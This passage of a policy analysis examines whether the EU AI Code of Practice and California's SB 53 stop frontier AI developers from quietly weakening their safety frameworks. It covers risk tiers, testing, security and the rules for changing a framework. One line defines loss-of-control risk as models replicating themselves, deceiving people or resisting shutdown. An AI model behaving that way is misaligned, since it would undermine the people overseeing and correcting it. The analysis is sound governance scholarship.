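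In the same statement, the chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". One such constraint is in the Code's stated purpose. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes that purpose as helping providers meet their existing obligations without creating new ones or extending old ones. This would have made a strict non-regression rule hard to justify, because the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a company might weaken a very cautious framework while still doing both.

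### The objection that law freezes immature practice

Companies and their trade associations worried more generally about putting safety commitments into law. In September 2024, before the first draft appeared, the technology industry association CCIA argued in *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024) that AI changes too quickly for traditional regulation. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it similarly said that the best policies are those that can adapt alongside the technology.

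This is a serious objection, because nobody yet knows how to measure most of these risks. Papadatos compared AI with aviation, where American regulators accept at most one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Decades of accident data support that number, and AI has no comparable data. A test fixed in law could also stay in force after it stopped being useful.

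Anthropic's example shows why flexibility is hard to regulate. It cited its latest revision, which "clarified which actors are in-scope" for the ASL-3 security standard, as a practical improvement based on a better understanding of the threats. Campos had described the same change, which narrowed insider protection, as a way out of a difficult requirement. A law that lets companies revise their frameworks as they learn, but not to escape difficult requirements, needs someone who can tell which kind of revision a company has made. In this case, Anthropic held most of the evidence.

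The drafters tried to avoid freezing current practice. They set goals, left companies to choose many of the methods, and let a company use a different method if it could show equal or better safety. They also required the "state of the art", a standard that changes as practice improves. Campos expected the AI Office to revise its view of the state of the art from time to time, so the requirements could keep up with the technology without a new law. A good new safety method might become something the Office asks of companies within eight to twelve months.

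The chairs also asked the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They had doubts about the AI Office's capacity to keep up. They wrote that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, and recommended a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people.

These provisions largely address the complaint about freezing, but they make the legal minimum less definite. A company deciding whether it may drop a particular test has to predict what the AI Office will regard as the state of the art.

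### The objection that companies will promise less

The most important objection to a ratchet is that companies will promise less because they know about it when they write their promises. In 2024, Euronews reported a related fear that companies would do no more than the minimum under the Code.

Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1980, using the example of planners who base next year's target on this year's output. A factory manager who produces as much as possible this year will face a higher target next year, and so has a reason to hold back. A company sets its own safety commitments, but in both cases performing well now creates an obligation later.

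An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a strong safety promise brings a company 4 units of reputation, and there is a one-in-two chance that keeping it will later cost 10. If the company can drop the promise at a cost of 2, it will do so in the bad case, and the promise has an expected value of 4 − ½ × 2 = 3. If it can never drop the promise, the expected value is 4 − ½ × 10 = −1, and the company will not make it. Suppose the company could also make a weaker promise, which brings 2 units of reputation and has the same chance of costing 2.

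| | Company can withdraw at a cost of 2 | Company can never withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Strong promise | 3 | −1 |
| Weak promise | 1 | 1 |

A company chooses the strong promise if it is free to withdraw it, and the weak one otherwise. A strict non-regression rule would therefore have produced the weaker framework.

That does not settle which outcome is safer. The company keeps the strong promise only in the half of cases where doing so turns out to be easy. It drops the promise in the other half, which are likely to be the cases where safety matters most, such as when a rival is close behind and the safeguards are delaying a release. It would keep the weak promise in all cases. But the company may have spent a year improving its security to honour the strong promise, and some of those improvements would remain after it changed the text.

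A legislator could also make withdrawal harder without forbidding it. If requiring public notice and reasons raised the cost of withdrawal from 2 to 5, the strong promise would still be worth 1.5, more than the weak one. The company would keep the promise whenever doing so cost less than 5, but would still withdraw in the example's bad case, where keeping it costs 10.

#### A floor outside the company's own text

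Supporters of the Code have a better reply, which is that the law can set the minimum itself. Suppose the law requires every developer to take the measure in the strong promise. Every company then faces the possible cost of 10 whatever its framework says, so none gains by promising less. A company can still promise more on the old terms, with an expected value of 3, and later fall back to the legal minimum. Papadatos called the Code as a whole a "regulatory floor", although he meant a base for future policies to build on.

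The reply works only for requirements that the law spells out. The Code leaves companies to define their own risk tiers, so they again have an incentive to make modest commitments. Campos noted that no company systematically announced in advance a test score at which it would stop, and he welcomed the Code's demand for measurable tiers. But a company that must choose such a score, and expects a regulator to hold it to that choice, has a reason to pick one it is sure it can comply with.

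The "state of the art" standard brings the problem closest to Weitzman's original. If a company develops an expensive safeguard and publishes its success, the AI Office may come to expect that safeguard from everyone, including the inventor, which might therefore prefer to keep quiet. But its rivals would also have to adopt the safeguard, and they would be starting later, so a company that is ahead on safety might welcome a rule that makes its own practice the standard.

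## What minimum content EU law fixed in July 2025

A developer can weaken its framework as far as the legal minimum. In July 2025, that minimum came from the AI Act, which puts four broad duties on every provider of a model with systemic risk, and the Code, which spells out how a signatory can meet them.

### Article 55

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. A provider can contest the presumption, but its own label for the model is not decisive. OpenAI said it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because the model was not a frontier model, but that explanation alone would not exempt the model from the Act.

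Article 55(1), in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes documented adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources, whether the risks come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
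- (c) track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- (d) give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

None of the four points mentions a safety framework, a capability threshold or a level of risk at which a provider must stop. Point (b) is the broadest, but it does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

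Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, mentions risk-management policies only as an example of how a provider can keep its systemic risks under control, introducing them with the words "including for example" (European Commission, *Recital 114*). Recitals explain what a law is for and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties by themselves. A provider with no framework could therefore comply with Article 55 if it tested its models thoroughly, dealt with the risks it found and could prove this to the Commission.

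Article 55 protects a framework only indirectly. Suppose OpenAI had not signed the Code and had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework after August 2025, when the duties began to apply. The Commission could not have objected to the deletion itself, only argued that persuasion was a possible systemic risk that OpenAI no longer assessed or mitigated properly. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act would have supported this argument, because it counts foreseeable harm to democratic processes among the systemic risks. But OpenAI could have replied that its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse were sufficient mitigation.

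### The Code as one route among several

Under Article 55(2), providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it meets the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

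Article 55(2) reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although CSET wrote that the Code offers it. The Code's statement of objectives describes the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance and adds that adherence is not "conclusive evidence". In principle, the Commission could find that a signatory had followed every measure and still breached Article 55.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, reported that, for providers that adhere to the Code, the Commission would focus enforcement on monitoring that adherence. So if a signatory weakens its framework, the Commission will probably begin by checking the new version against the Code.

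Article 56 required the AI Office to aim for codes that cover the types and sources of systemic risk and the measures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to the risks. It did not mention safety frameworks either. The Code's drafters chose to require a framework and cited Article 55(1) as the main legal basis.

#### Developers outside the Code

A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must meet the four duties in Article 55(1) but not the Code's more detailed ones. No text obliges it to name particular risks, define risk tiers or hire outside evaluators. The Commission warned in its guidelines that such providers might receive more requests for information. The AI Office may also use the Code informally to judge what is "adequate", as Latham & Watkins expected. Meta could still argue that another method reduces the risk just as well, and the Commission would have to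 answer that argument on its merits.

A current signatory could do the same. Because the Code is voluntary, a developer that found it too demanding could stop relying on it and propose alternative means of compliance to the Commission. It would lose the lighter paperwork and legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories, and its sudden departure would attract attention. But the Code's detailed minimum binds a developer only while it relies on the Code.

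The minimum can also change for everyone. A harmonised standard could replace the Code, and the AI Office should encourage the "review and adaptation" of codes, according to the European Commission's *Recital 116* page. A future version could be stricter or looser than the July 2025 text, as long as it still covered the Act's duties.

### The contents of a Code Framework

The safety chapter, which the Commission publishes on its page for the Code, sets out specific measures under each of its commitments. In Measure 1.1, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, list what a Code Framework must contain. It needs a "high-level description" of how the developer assesses and mitigates systemic risk, both now and in its plans. It must also include:

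- the trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the developer will run lighter tests during a model's life;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the risk tiers, with a justification;
- the safeguards the developer would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether and how outside actors, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed;
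- who is responsible for managing systemic risk;
- how the developer will update the framework.

The estimate goes beyond what companies had usually promised. It may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic had switched to "informal" forecasts in October 2024, when it dropped its fixed sixfold buffer. A signatory must give reasons for its forecasts in a document it gives to the AI Office, so they cannot be entirely informal.

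Most of the other items are headings, and the developer decides what to write under them, subject to general standards. Between March and July 2025, the drafters strengthened the commitment to have a framework, but Paul, Weiss found that the final Code gave less detail than the drafts on what a framework should include and relied more on general principles. The firm thought the Commission might be hoping that the market would reach a consensus on the rest.

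#### Open standards

The Code's glossary defines two terms that recur throughout the Code. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practices are the methods that providers themselves accept as the best available.

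The difference matters if companies loosen their frameworks together. If every major developer stopped running uplift trials with novices, best practice might fall, since it depends on what providers accept. The state of the art need not fall, because researchers would still know that the trials give better evidence than a written quiz. A measure that requires the state of the art resists collective weakening better than one that requires only what is appropriate. However, the Code's recitals allow an exception where a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

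The table's second column lists what every signatory must do, the third lists standards on which the AI Office and the developer could reasonably disagree, and the fourth lists what the developer chooses.

| Subject | Fixed by the text | Open standard | Set by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Measure 1.1) | The headings it must cover | "State-of-the-art" as a whole | What it writes under each heading |
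| Risks (2.1, Appendix 1.4) | Four specified systemic risks | A structured process for finding others | Which other risks it counts as systemic |
| Risk tiers (4.1) | Capability-based and measurable; at least one not yet reached | "Appropriate" tiers | The level at which each tier begins |
| Safety margin (4.1) | A margin for uncertainty | "Appropriate for the systemic risk" | Its size |
| Decision to proceed (4.2) | No proceeding unless the risk is acceptable | "Appropriate measures" if it is not | What counts as acceptable, with reasons |
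| Evaluations (3.2, Appendix 3) | Valid, reproducible tests before release, with open-ended testing | "State-of-the-art" methods; "adequate" time and staff | Which tests to run |
| External evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | Independent testing, with two exceptions | "Adequately qualified" evaluators | Whom to appoint |
| Safety mitigations (5.1) | Some mitigations, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable | "Sufficiently robust" against attack | Which mitigations to use |
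| Security Goal (6.1) | Protection against non-state attackers and insiders | "Other expected threat actors" | Whether to name hostile states |
| Security measures (6.2, Appendix 4) | A list of objectives, each with a standard measure | "As appropriate" for several of them | Equivalent alternatives, and the stages of introduction |

### Four risks every signatory must assess

Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to look for systemic risks itself, considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also assess the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever its own search finds.

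Loss of control covers cases where people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model, including because it replicates itself, deceives people or improves other AI systems. Harmful manipulation means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category covers accidents as well as attacks. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure.

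This is probably the firmest part of the Code's minimum content. A signatory may replace tiers with a different kind of criterion if tiers do not suit a systemic risk, but Measure 4.1 does not allow this for the four specified risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research categories. If it had made the same changes to a Code Framework, it would still have needed measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control and the combined weapons category. Anthropic's 2024 policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks, would also have fallen short.

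The definitions still leave some room. A company could reasonably argue that ordinary political persuasion, such as one user writing a speech, does not target large populations. It could also put several dangers into one tier and test mainly for the easiest to measure. For example, a signatory might test biological threats in detail and give nuclear ones a short paragraph, though it would have to defend that choice as state of the art.

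### Testing

The Code is most specific about testing and security. A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and Appendix 3 sets conditions for the tests. Results must withstand scrutiny, apply in the real world and be reproducible. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out the full extent of a model's abilities, known as elicitation, and these must at least match the methods the relevant attackers could use. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed lapses in its elicitation in 2024, whereas a signatory must explain its methods to the AI Office in a report on each model.

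Appendix 3 also addresses part of Steven Adler's complaint about fine-tuned models. It lists fine-tuning as one way to draw out a model's abilities, and safeguards must withstand attacks that use fine-tuning to remove them. The glossary's definition of a model covers its versions, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few or no safeguards, so a developer cannot test only the version it sells.

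The drafters came closest to fixing an amount of testing in an example, where they wrote that at least 20 business days would be appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, including the time to design, run and analyse the tests. A company could depart from this figure with good reasons, since the binding requirement is enough time to do the work competently. Still, the figure gives the AI Office a benchmark to compare a three-day review with, which critics lacked when they accused OpenAI of shortening its safety reviews.

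A signatory must also let independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The signatory is also exempt if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot find anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing outside tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

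### Safeguards and security

Measure 5.1 of the Code gives eight examples of safety mitigations, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users at first. A signatory need not use any particular one. It may drop a safeguard it promised in its framework, such as output filters, if its other safeguards are appropriate and withstand attack.

For security, by contrast, a signatory must define a Security Goal that names the attackers it will protect against, including at least non-state external threats and insiders. The glossary describes the external threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who have no existing access to the target and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Appendix 4 lists objectives with a standard measure for each. The measures include an internal register of every device that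 holds the model's parameters, at least 256-bit encryption, reviews of who has access at least every six months, background checks on staff who might reach the parameters, and periodic integrity tests of personnel.

In May 2025, Anthropic revised its policy to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, a group that included anyone with access to systems that process model weights. The Code defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and lists senior managers and senior researchers as examples. A Security Goal that left out everyone with access to the weights would be hard to reconcile with that definition. Anthropic's revision broke no rule because it came two months before the Code, and the company may have kept its internal controls while promising less. Signatories, however, must now have some protection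 against such insiders.

The Code allows more freedom over state-backed hackers. They are not on the minimum list of threat actors, though a signatory must add "other expected threat actors", taking its models' current and expected capabilities into account. A company could argue in 2025 that it did not expect a state to target it. That argument gets weaker as models become more valuable, but the company still judges first. Signatories may also replace the standard measures in Appendix 4 with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, and may introduce security in stages as a model grows more capable.

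### How the Code compares with company practice

The Code's minimum prevents more weakening if it is close to what companies had already promised, and may force improvements if it exceeds those promises. CSET thought the minimum went far beyond industry practice, and cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed said they did substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

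A study from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang, Campos and colleagues), makes a closer comparison. It matches quotations describing industry practice to the Code's safety and security measures, and lists the measures for which it found fewer than three relevant quotations. This is a sensible way to find out which requirements have a precedent in the industry and which are new.

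A count of quotations cannot show compliance, because a quotation proves only that a company described a practice. Vague sentences about insider threats from three companies would count as much as three detailed procedures. A low count may also mean that companies do the work without publishing anything about it, which is plausible for security. And since companies revise their documents, a count made in one year may overstate the support in the next.

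But some voluntary promises were more definite than anything in the Code. In its first policy, Anthropic promised a test every three months and a sixfold safety buffer, and the Code has neither. A signatory with such promises in its Code Framework could replace them with less exact ones and still include everything Measure 1.1 lists.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, the central rule, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or will foreseeably soon stop being so, signatories must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Because the duty covers development as well as release, it is stricter than the frameworks in METR's survey that had no conditions for halting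 development.

But the developer decides what "acceptable" means by defining its own tiers, within limits set by the Code. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, although a developer may add other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches its top tier has to write a new one. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, to define its next safety level before training a model that reached the one below, but later loosened it.

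A hypothetical example shows how much freedom signatories still have. Two signatories test the same model by measuring the share of novices who pass a practical biology exam with its help. The result is 45%, which both treat as 55% after adding a 10-point safety margin. Both have a tier at which the risk becomes unacceptable without extra safeguards, and a further tier at 80%.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
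|---|---|---|
| Test result plus margin | 55% | 55% |
| Tier that demands extra safeguards | 50% | 60% |
| Consequence under Measure 4.2 | Must add safeguards and reassess first | May proceed |

Both frameworks satisfy the rules on the form of the tiers. Both developers also follow their own frameworks fully, yet only Developer A has to hold the model back. If Developer A later raised its tier from 50% to 60%, its framework would still have all the required parts.

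The main restraint is the duty to give reasons. Developer B must justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For each model it must also give the AI Office a detailed justification, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would fail. The Office could ask why 60% is safe when a competitor stops at 50%. The recitals would support that question, because they refer to the precautionary principle and state that signatories are to read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

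How much that restrains developers depends on the evidence. Developer B might reply that its exam is easier than real laboratory work, so a score of 60% corresponds to a lower real danger. There is no agreed way to convert exam scores into the probability of an attack, and the Code does not supply one. Risk estimates may even be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical". A regulator can reject a bad explanation more easily than it can prove that the right number is 50%.

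CSET acknowledged that providers set their own level of acceptable risk, but argued that defining it beforehand ensures they cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is near. Measure 1.1 partly supports this argument by requiring a signatory to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. But the signatory may revise the framework after approving it, so "ensures" is too strong.

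### Competitor clauses

Neither Article 55 nor the Code expressly allows or forbids a developer to lower its safeguards because a rival has none. The drafters presumably knew about the practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses allowing it in their frameworks when they finished the Code.

Measure 4.2 bars a developer from releasing a model whose risk it has judged unacceptable, even if a competitor has already done so, because the measure has no exception for what competitors do. A developer is more likely to use Anthropic's 2024 marginal-risk argument and say that its model's risk is acceptable because the model adds little to the danger a competitor has already created.

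The Code's wording gives that argument some support. The weapons risk in Appendix 1.4 includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and a developer cannot lower those barriers much further if a rival has already removed them. The drafters also list analysis of other models' capabilities among the information a signatory might gather, and developers may include "other suitable metrics" in their tiers.

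The stronger textual argument supports the opposite view. The Code requires that the risks "stemming from the model" be acceptable, and an attack carried out with a model's help stems from that model even if the attacker could have used another. The Act also ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that only matches its rivals therefore still counts as a source of systemic risk.

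A few provisions do take other companies' models into account, but none works as a general competitor clause.

- *Security.* Under Commitment 6, a model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Another company's open release can therefore end a signatory's security duties for an older or smaller model. It does not lift the duty to make sure that the model's other risks are acceptable.
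- *Similar models.* Appendix 2 lets a signatory skip some steps for a model that is similarly safe to a "safe reference model". A competitor's product could serve as the reference only if the signatory had the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so a reckless rival's model does not qualify.
- *Outside influence.* Measure 1.1 makes a signatory describe whether and how outside actors influence its decision to proceed. A company might describe a procedure for consulting a government when a rival releases something dangerous, but describing it would not excuse the company from Measure 4.2.

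The Code would be more likely to allow OpenAI's clause than Anthropic's 2024 version. A signatory could include OpenAI's conditions, such as staying more protective than the rival, in its criteria for acceptable risk and try to justify them. Anthropic's clause set no such minimum, so a signatory would find it much harder to explain how the clause kept the risk acceptable. In either case, the AI Office would have to decide whether "acceptable" refers to the danger from the model itself or only to what the model adds.

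## What a developer must do to change its framework under the Code

A signatory that revises its Code Framework must keep the Code's minimum content in the new version. Beyond that minimum, the Code mainly regulates how the signatory makes the change. Measure 1.3 covers updating the framework, Measure 1.4 covers telling the AI Office, and Measure 10.2 covers telling the public (Samwald et al.).

Suppose a signatory has promised to run uplift trials with novices before every release and now wants to replace them with a written biology quiz. The steps below show how the Code applies to that change.

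### Deciding to update

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to update their frameworks "as appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The measure sets out when companies have to update, but it does not forbid updates made for bad reasons. A strict reading of "appropriate" might still prevent a company from dropping its trials just to save money, but the company could describe almost any cut in terms of risk. For example, it could argue that the trials kept its testers from studying more dangerous models. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for testing less often.

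The measure also requires a signatory to carry out a Framework assessment every 12 months, counting from the day it places a model on the market. It must do one sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it. Examples include safeguards becoming less effective and a serious incident involving a similar model.

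In the assessment, the signatory must consider whether its framework suits the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months. It must also list each time it failed to follow the framework, explain why, and make a remediation plan if it might fail again. Anthropic voluntarily published a similar list in October 2024, then changed or clarified three of the four requirements it had missed. Under the Code, a remediation plan seems meant to bring the signatory's conduct into line with the framework, because the Code refers to measures that ensure "continued adherence". However, nothing stops the signatory from rewriting the framework afterwards.

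A signatory doesn't need to complete an assessment before it changes its framework. An assessment is one occasion for an update, but the company in the example could also drop its trials between assessments. Measure 1.4 also doesn't require it to send the assessment to the AI Office, though the Office could probably obtain it under Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions and show them on request.

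### Approving the change inside the company

Under the Code, a new version is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the signatory's own governance procedures require. The signatory must describe in its framework how it confirms updates, but the Code does not specify who must approve them, so a signatory could leave the decision to a single executive. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave the decision to the board, which first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, gives it to the people who oversee and audit risk management.

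A company can also change the procedure for updating its framework, because that procedure is part of the framework. For example, a board could hand its power of approval to the chief executive in January, and the chief executive could drop the uplift trials in March. The AI Office would receive both versions.

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to make the board or a suitable independent body responsible for overseeing risk management. That body could hardly fulfil that responsibility without seeing major revisions to the framework.

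### The changelog and the notice

The signatory must include a changelog with any update, giving a version number, a date, and a description of how and why the framework changed. The word "any" is useful because companies have called significant changes minor. Anthropic's October 2024 changelog covered what the company considered the most notable changes and left out the competitor clause. A signatory that did the same could not easily argue that its changelog described how the framework had changed.

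The Code sets no standard for a developer's reasons for changing its framework. The company in the example could write that its trials had not been informative enough, and the AI Office would have to ask for the evidence. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of why it chose a particular method to comply with the Code, so it should be able to answer.

The signatory must give the AI Office access to the full, unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The signatory may already be using the new version by then, because the Code contains no waiting period and does not require the Office to approve the change.

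The Code sets stricter rules for changes to models than for changes to frameworks. Before a signatory releases a deliberate change that undermines its case for a model's safety, it must finish a new risk assessment and update its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office to justify releasing the model. Another measure lets a signatory deliver a Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The measures on framework updates contain no comparable condition.

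The Code probably controls what a company does to its models more tightly than what it writes in its framework. The glossary treats a model whose safeguards have changed as a different version of that model. If a signatory removed the output filters from a model on sale, it would arguably have to reassess the model first. If it kept the filters but deleted the promise to use them from its framework, it would only have to notify the AI Office afterwards. A few months later it could switch the filters off without breaking its framework, although it would still have to show that the risk remained acceptable.

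### No non-regression rule

The safety chapter does not require a signatory to show that its new framework is at least as strong as the one it replaces. The closest it comes is on security, where a signatory that departs from a standard security measure must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective. But the objective comes from the Code's own list, so the company may still abandon any security promise that went beyond that list.

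A company can weaken its framework and still pass the annual assessment, because it judges whether the framework is adequate for the risks and does not have to compare it with last year's version. For example, a company that cuts its safeguards from ten to six passes if six are enough.

A lawyer could argue that the Code's recitals imply a rule against weakening frameworks. The recitals describe updates as a response to improving model capabilities, which suggests that frameworks should grow stronger as models do. They also state that signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating risk. The argument is reasonable and would count against a company that loosened its framework for no safety reason, but it would not help much against a company that claimed its old test was useless, since removing a useless test is consistent with that aim.

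### What the public would see

Outsiders may learn nothing about the change. Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish a summary of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A signatory need not publish a framework summary if each of its models is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's conditions.

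The signatory is the first to judge what publication is necessary. A critic could argue that publication is nearly always necessary for frontier models, because outside researchers find flaws that the company has missed, and the recitals acknowledge that engaging civil society and academia is important. The company could reply that the AI Office and the external evaluators already provide enough scrutiny, and the measure does not settle the disagreement.

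The publication requirement also sets no deadline for the summary and does not mention the changelog. Six months later, the company could publish a new summary that describes the written quiz but omits the fact that it replaced anything. METR noted that the final Code had weaker public transparency requirements than the third draft.

### The duty to stay "at least state-of-the-art"

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to update their frameworks so that they remain "at least state-of-the-art". It is not a non-regression rule, because the company compares its framework with the forefront of the field at the time of the update, not with its own previous version.

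This duty is stricter than a non-regression rule in one respect. A company that left its 2025 framework untouched until 2028 would satisfy a non-regression rule but would probably fail this duty, because better methods would have appeared in the meantime. The duty is weaker in another respect. A company may have adopted innovative methods that "go beyond" the state of the art, as the glossary puts it, and the duty allows it to drop back to the state of the art.

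The standard would make it somewhat harder for the signatory to replace its trials with a quiz. Evaluations must be state-of-the-art and their results must be informative about the real world, and a written quiz is weak evidence of what a person could do in a laboratory. But the Code lists question sets and human uplift studies as examples of evaluation methods and requires neither. The signatory could defend combining a quiz with automated laboratory tasks.

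It is also hard to tell whether a whole framework is state-of-the-art, because a revision can weaken one part and strengthen another, and the Code has no method for adding up the changes. Anthropic's 2024 revision, for example, made testing less frequent but added thresholds for AI research. METR wrote that it did not believe its own template was state-of-the-art, although it had built the template from the Code, California's law and the common elements of company frameworks, and had added many examples from published research.

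### When every developer loosens at once

A company that loosens its framework alone will look worse than its rivals. If all the major developers loosen theirs together, none stands out, and the standard itself may fall. How far it could fall depends on the difference between best practice and the state of the art.

Changelogs could help to lower the standard of best practice, because that standard depends on what providers accept. A company that drops a method usually says the method wasn't very good, so a series of changelogs criticising uplift trials could become evidence that providers no longer accept such trials.

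The state of the art is more stable, because research and technology do not disappear when companies stop using them. But it also includes governance, which consists largely of the rules that organisations adopt. If only one company has the most cautious rule in the field and gives it up, that rule may no longer count as state of the art.

In a hypothetical example, four developers each have a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests and a risk tier based on how well novices do in an exam with the model's help. All four then loosen both the filter and the tier.

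| | Before | After | Does the state of the art fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that the filter blocks | 90%, 95%, 95% and 99% | 85% at all four | Probably not, because the 99% filter still exists and anyone with access can test it |
| Exam score at which the developer must add safeguards | 40%, 50%, 50% and 60% | 70% at all four | Possibly, because no research shows that 50% was the right level |

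A developer might even present its 85% filter as more precise. A strict filter also blocks harmless questions from biologists, and under the recitals, it counts as progress when a company reduces a risk while keeping a model's beneficial abilities. The developer would have to show that the filter still dealt with the risk, and the AI Office could test that claim.

With the exam score, the Office would have little to test. It could point out that all four companies used to stop earlier. It would know this even if the public did not, because it holds the full text of every version. The companies could answer that they had since learned more about the risk, and if that were true, the new tier might be better than the old one.

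The moving-standard problem is therefore worst for tiers and for rules on whether to proceed, the parts of a framework that matter most when a company is rushing to release a model. The state of the art for test methods and technical safeguards should hold up reasonably well, as long as researchers outside the companies continue their work.

Fixed numbers would have avoided much of the problem, since a requirement to block 95% of dangerous requests would not change with industry practice. But the drafters left out performance indicators. The Commission's opinion on the Code noted their absence but considered the reporting commitments adequate for now, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

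The AI Office could also stop the standard from falling by stating what it regards as the state of the art, because under the recitals signatories are to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with its guidance. The European Commission mentions such guidance in its *General FAQ* and promises to review the Code at least every two years. Adding a non-regression rule to the Code itself would be harder, because companies that disliked the rule could decline it. The Commission will share any new text with the signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it, and a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time.

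### California's rule on changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had, together with their affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Many signatories of the Code are too small for the law to cover, but the leading American developers probably have to follow both the law and the Code.

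| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Any update | A "material modification" |
| Who receives the new version | The AI Office, in full; the public gets a summary if necessary | The public, with redactions |
| Deadline | Five business days after confirmation, for the AI Office; none for the public | 30 days |
| Reasons | A changelog saying how and why | A published justification |
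| Regular review | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | At least once a year |
| Standard for the content | Minimum content, and "at least state-of-the-art" overall | A description of the company's approach to ten subjects |

California's rule is much better for readers outside the company. A developer that makes a material change must publish the whole modified framework and explain the change. It may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. In the EU, the developer has to publish a summary only if it considers one necessary.

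California's law does not define "material", so a developer might decide that a reworded footnote does not count as a material change. No official automatically receives the full text. The law also sets a lower standard for what a framework must contain. A developer has to describe how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law does not require the thresholds to be appropriate or the safeguards to be sufficient.

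Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" when competition intensifies. This is accurate, but developers can still abandon commitments openly. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer breaks its own framework, but the developer can avoid that by changing the framework first. It can also keep the change quiet for a while. If it modified its framework on 1 March and released a model on 2 March, it would have until 31 March to publish the new text.

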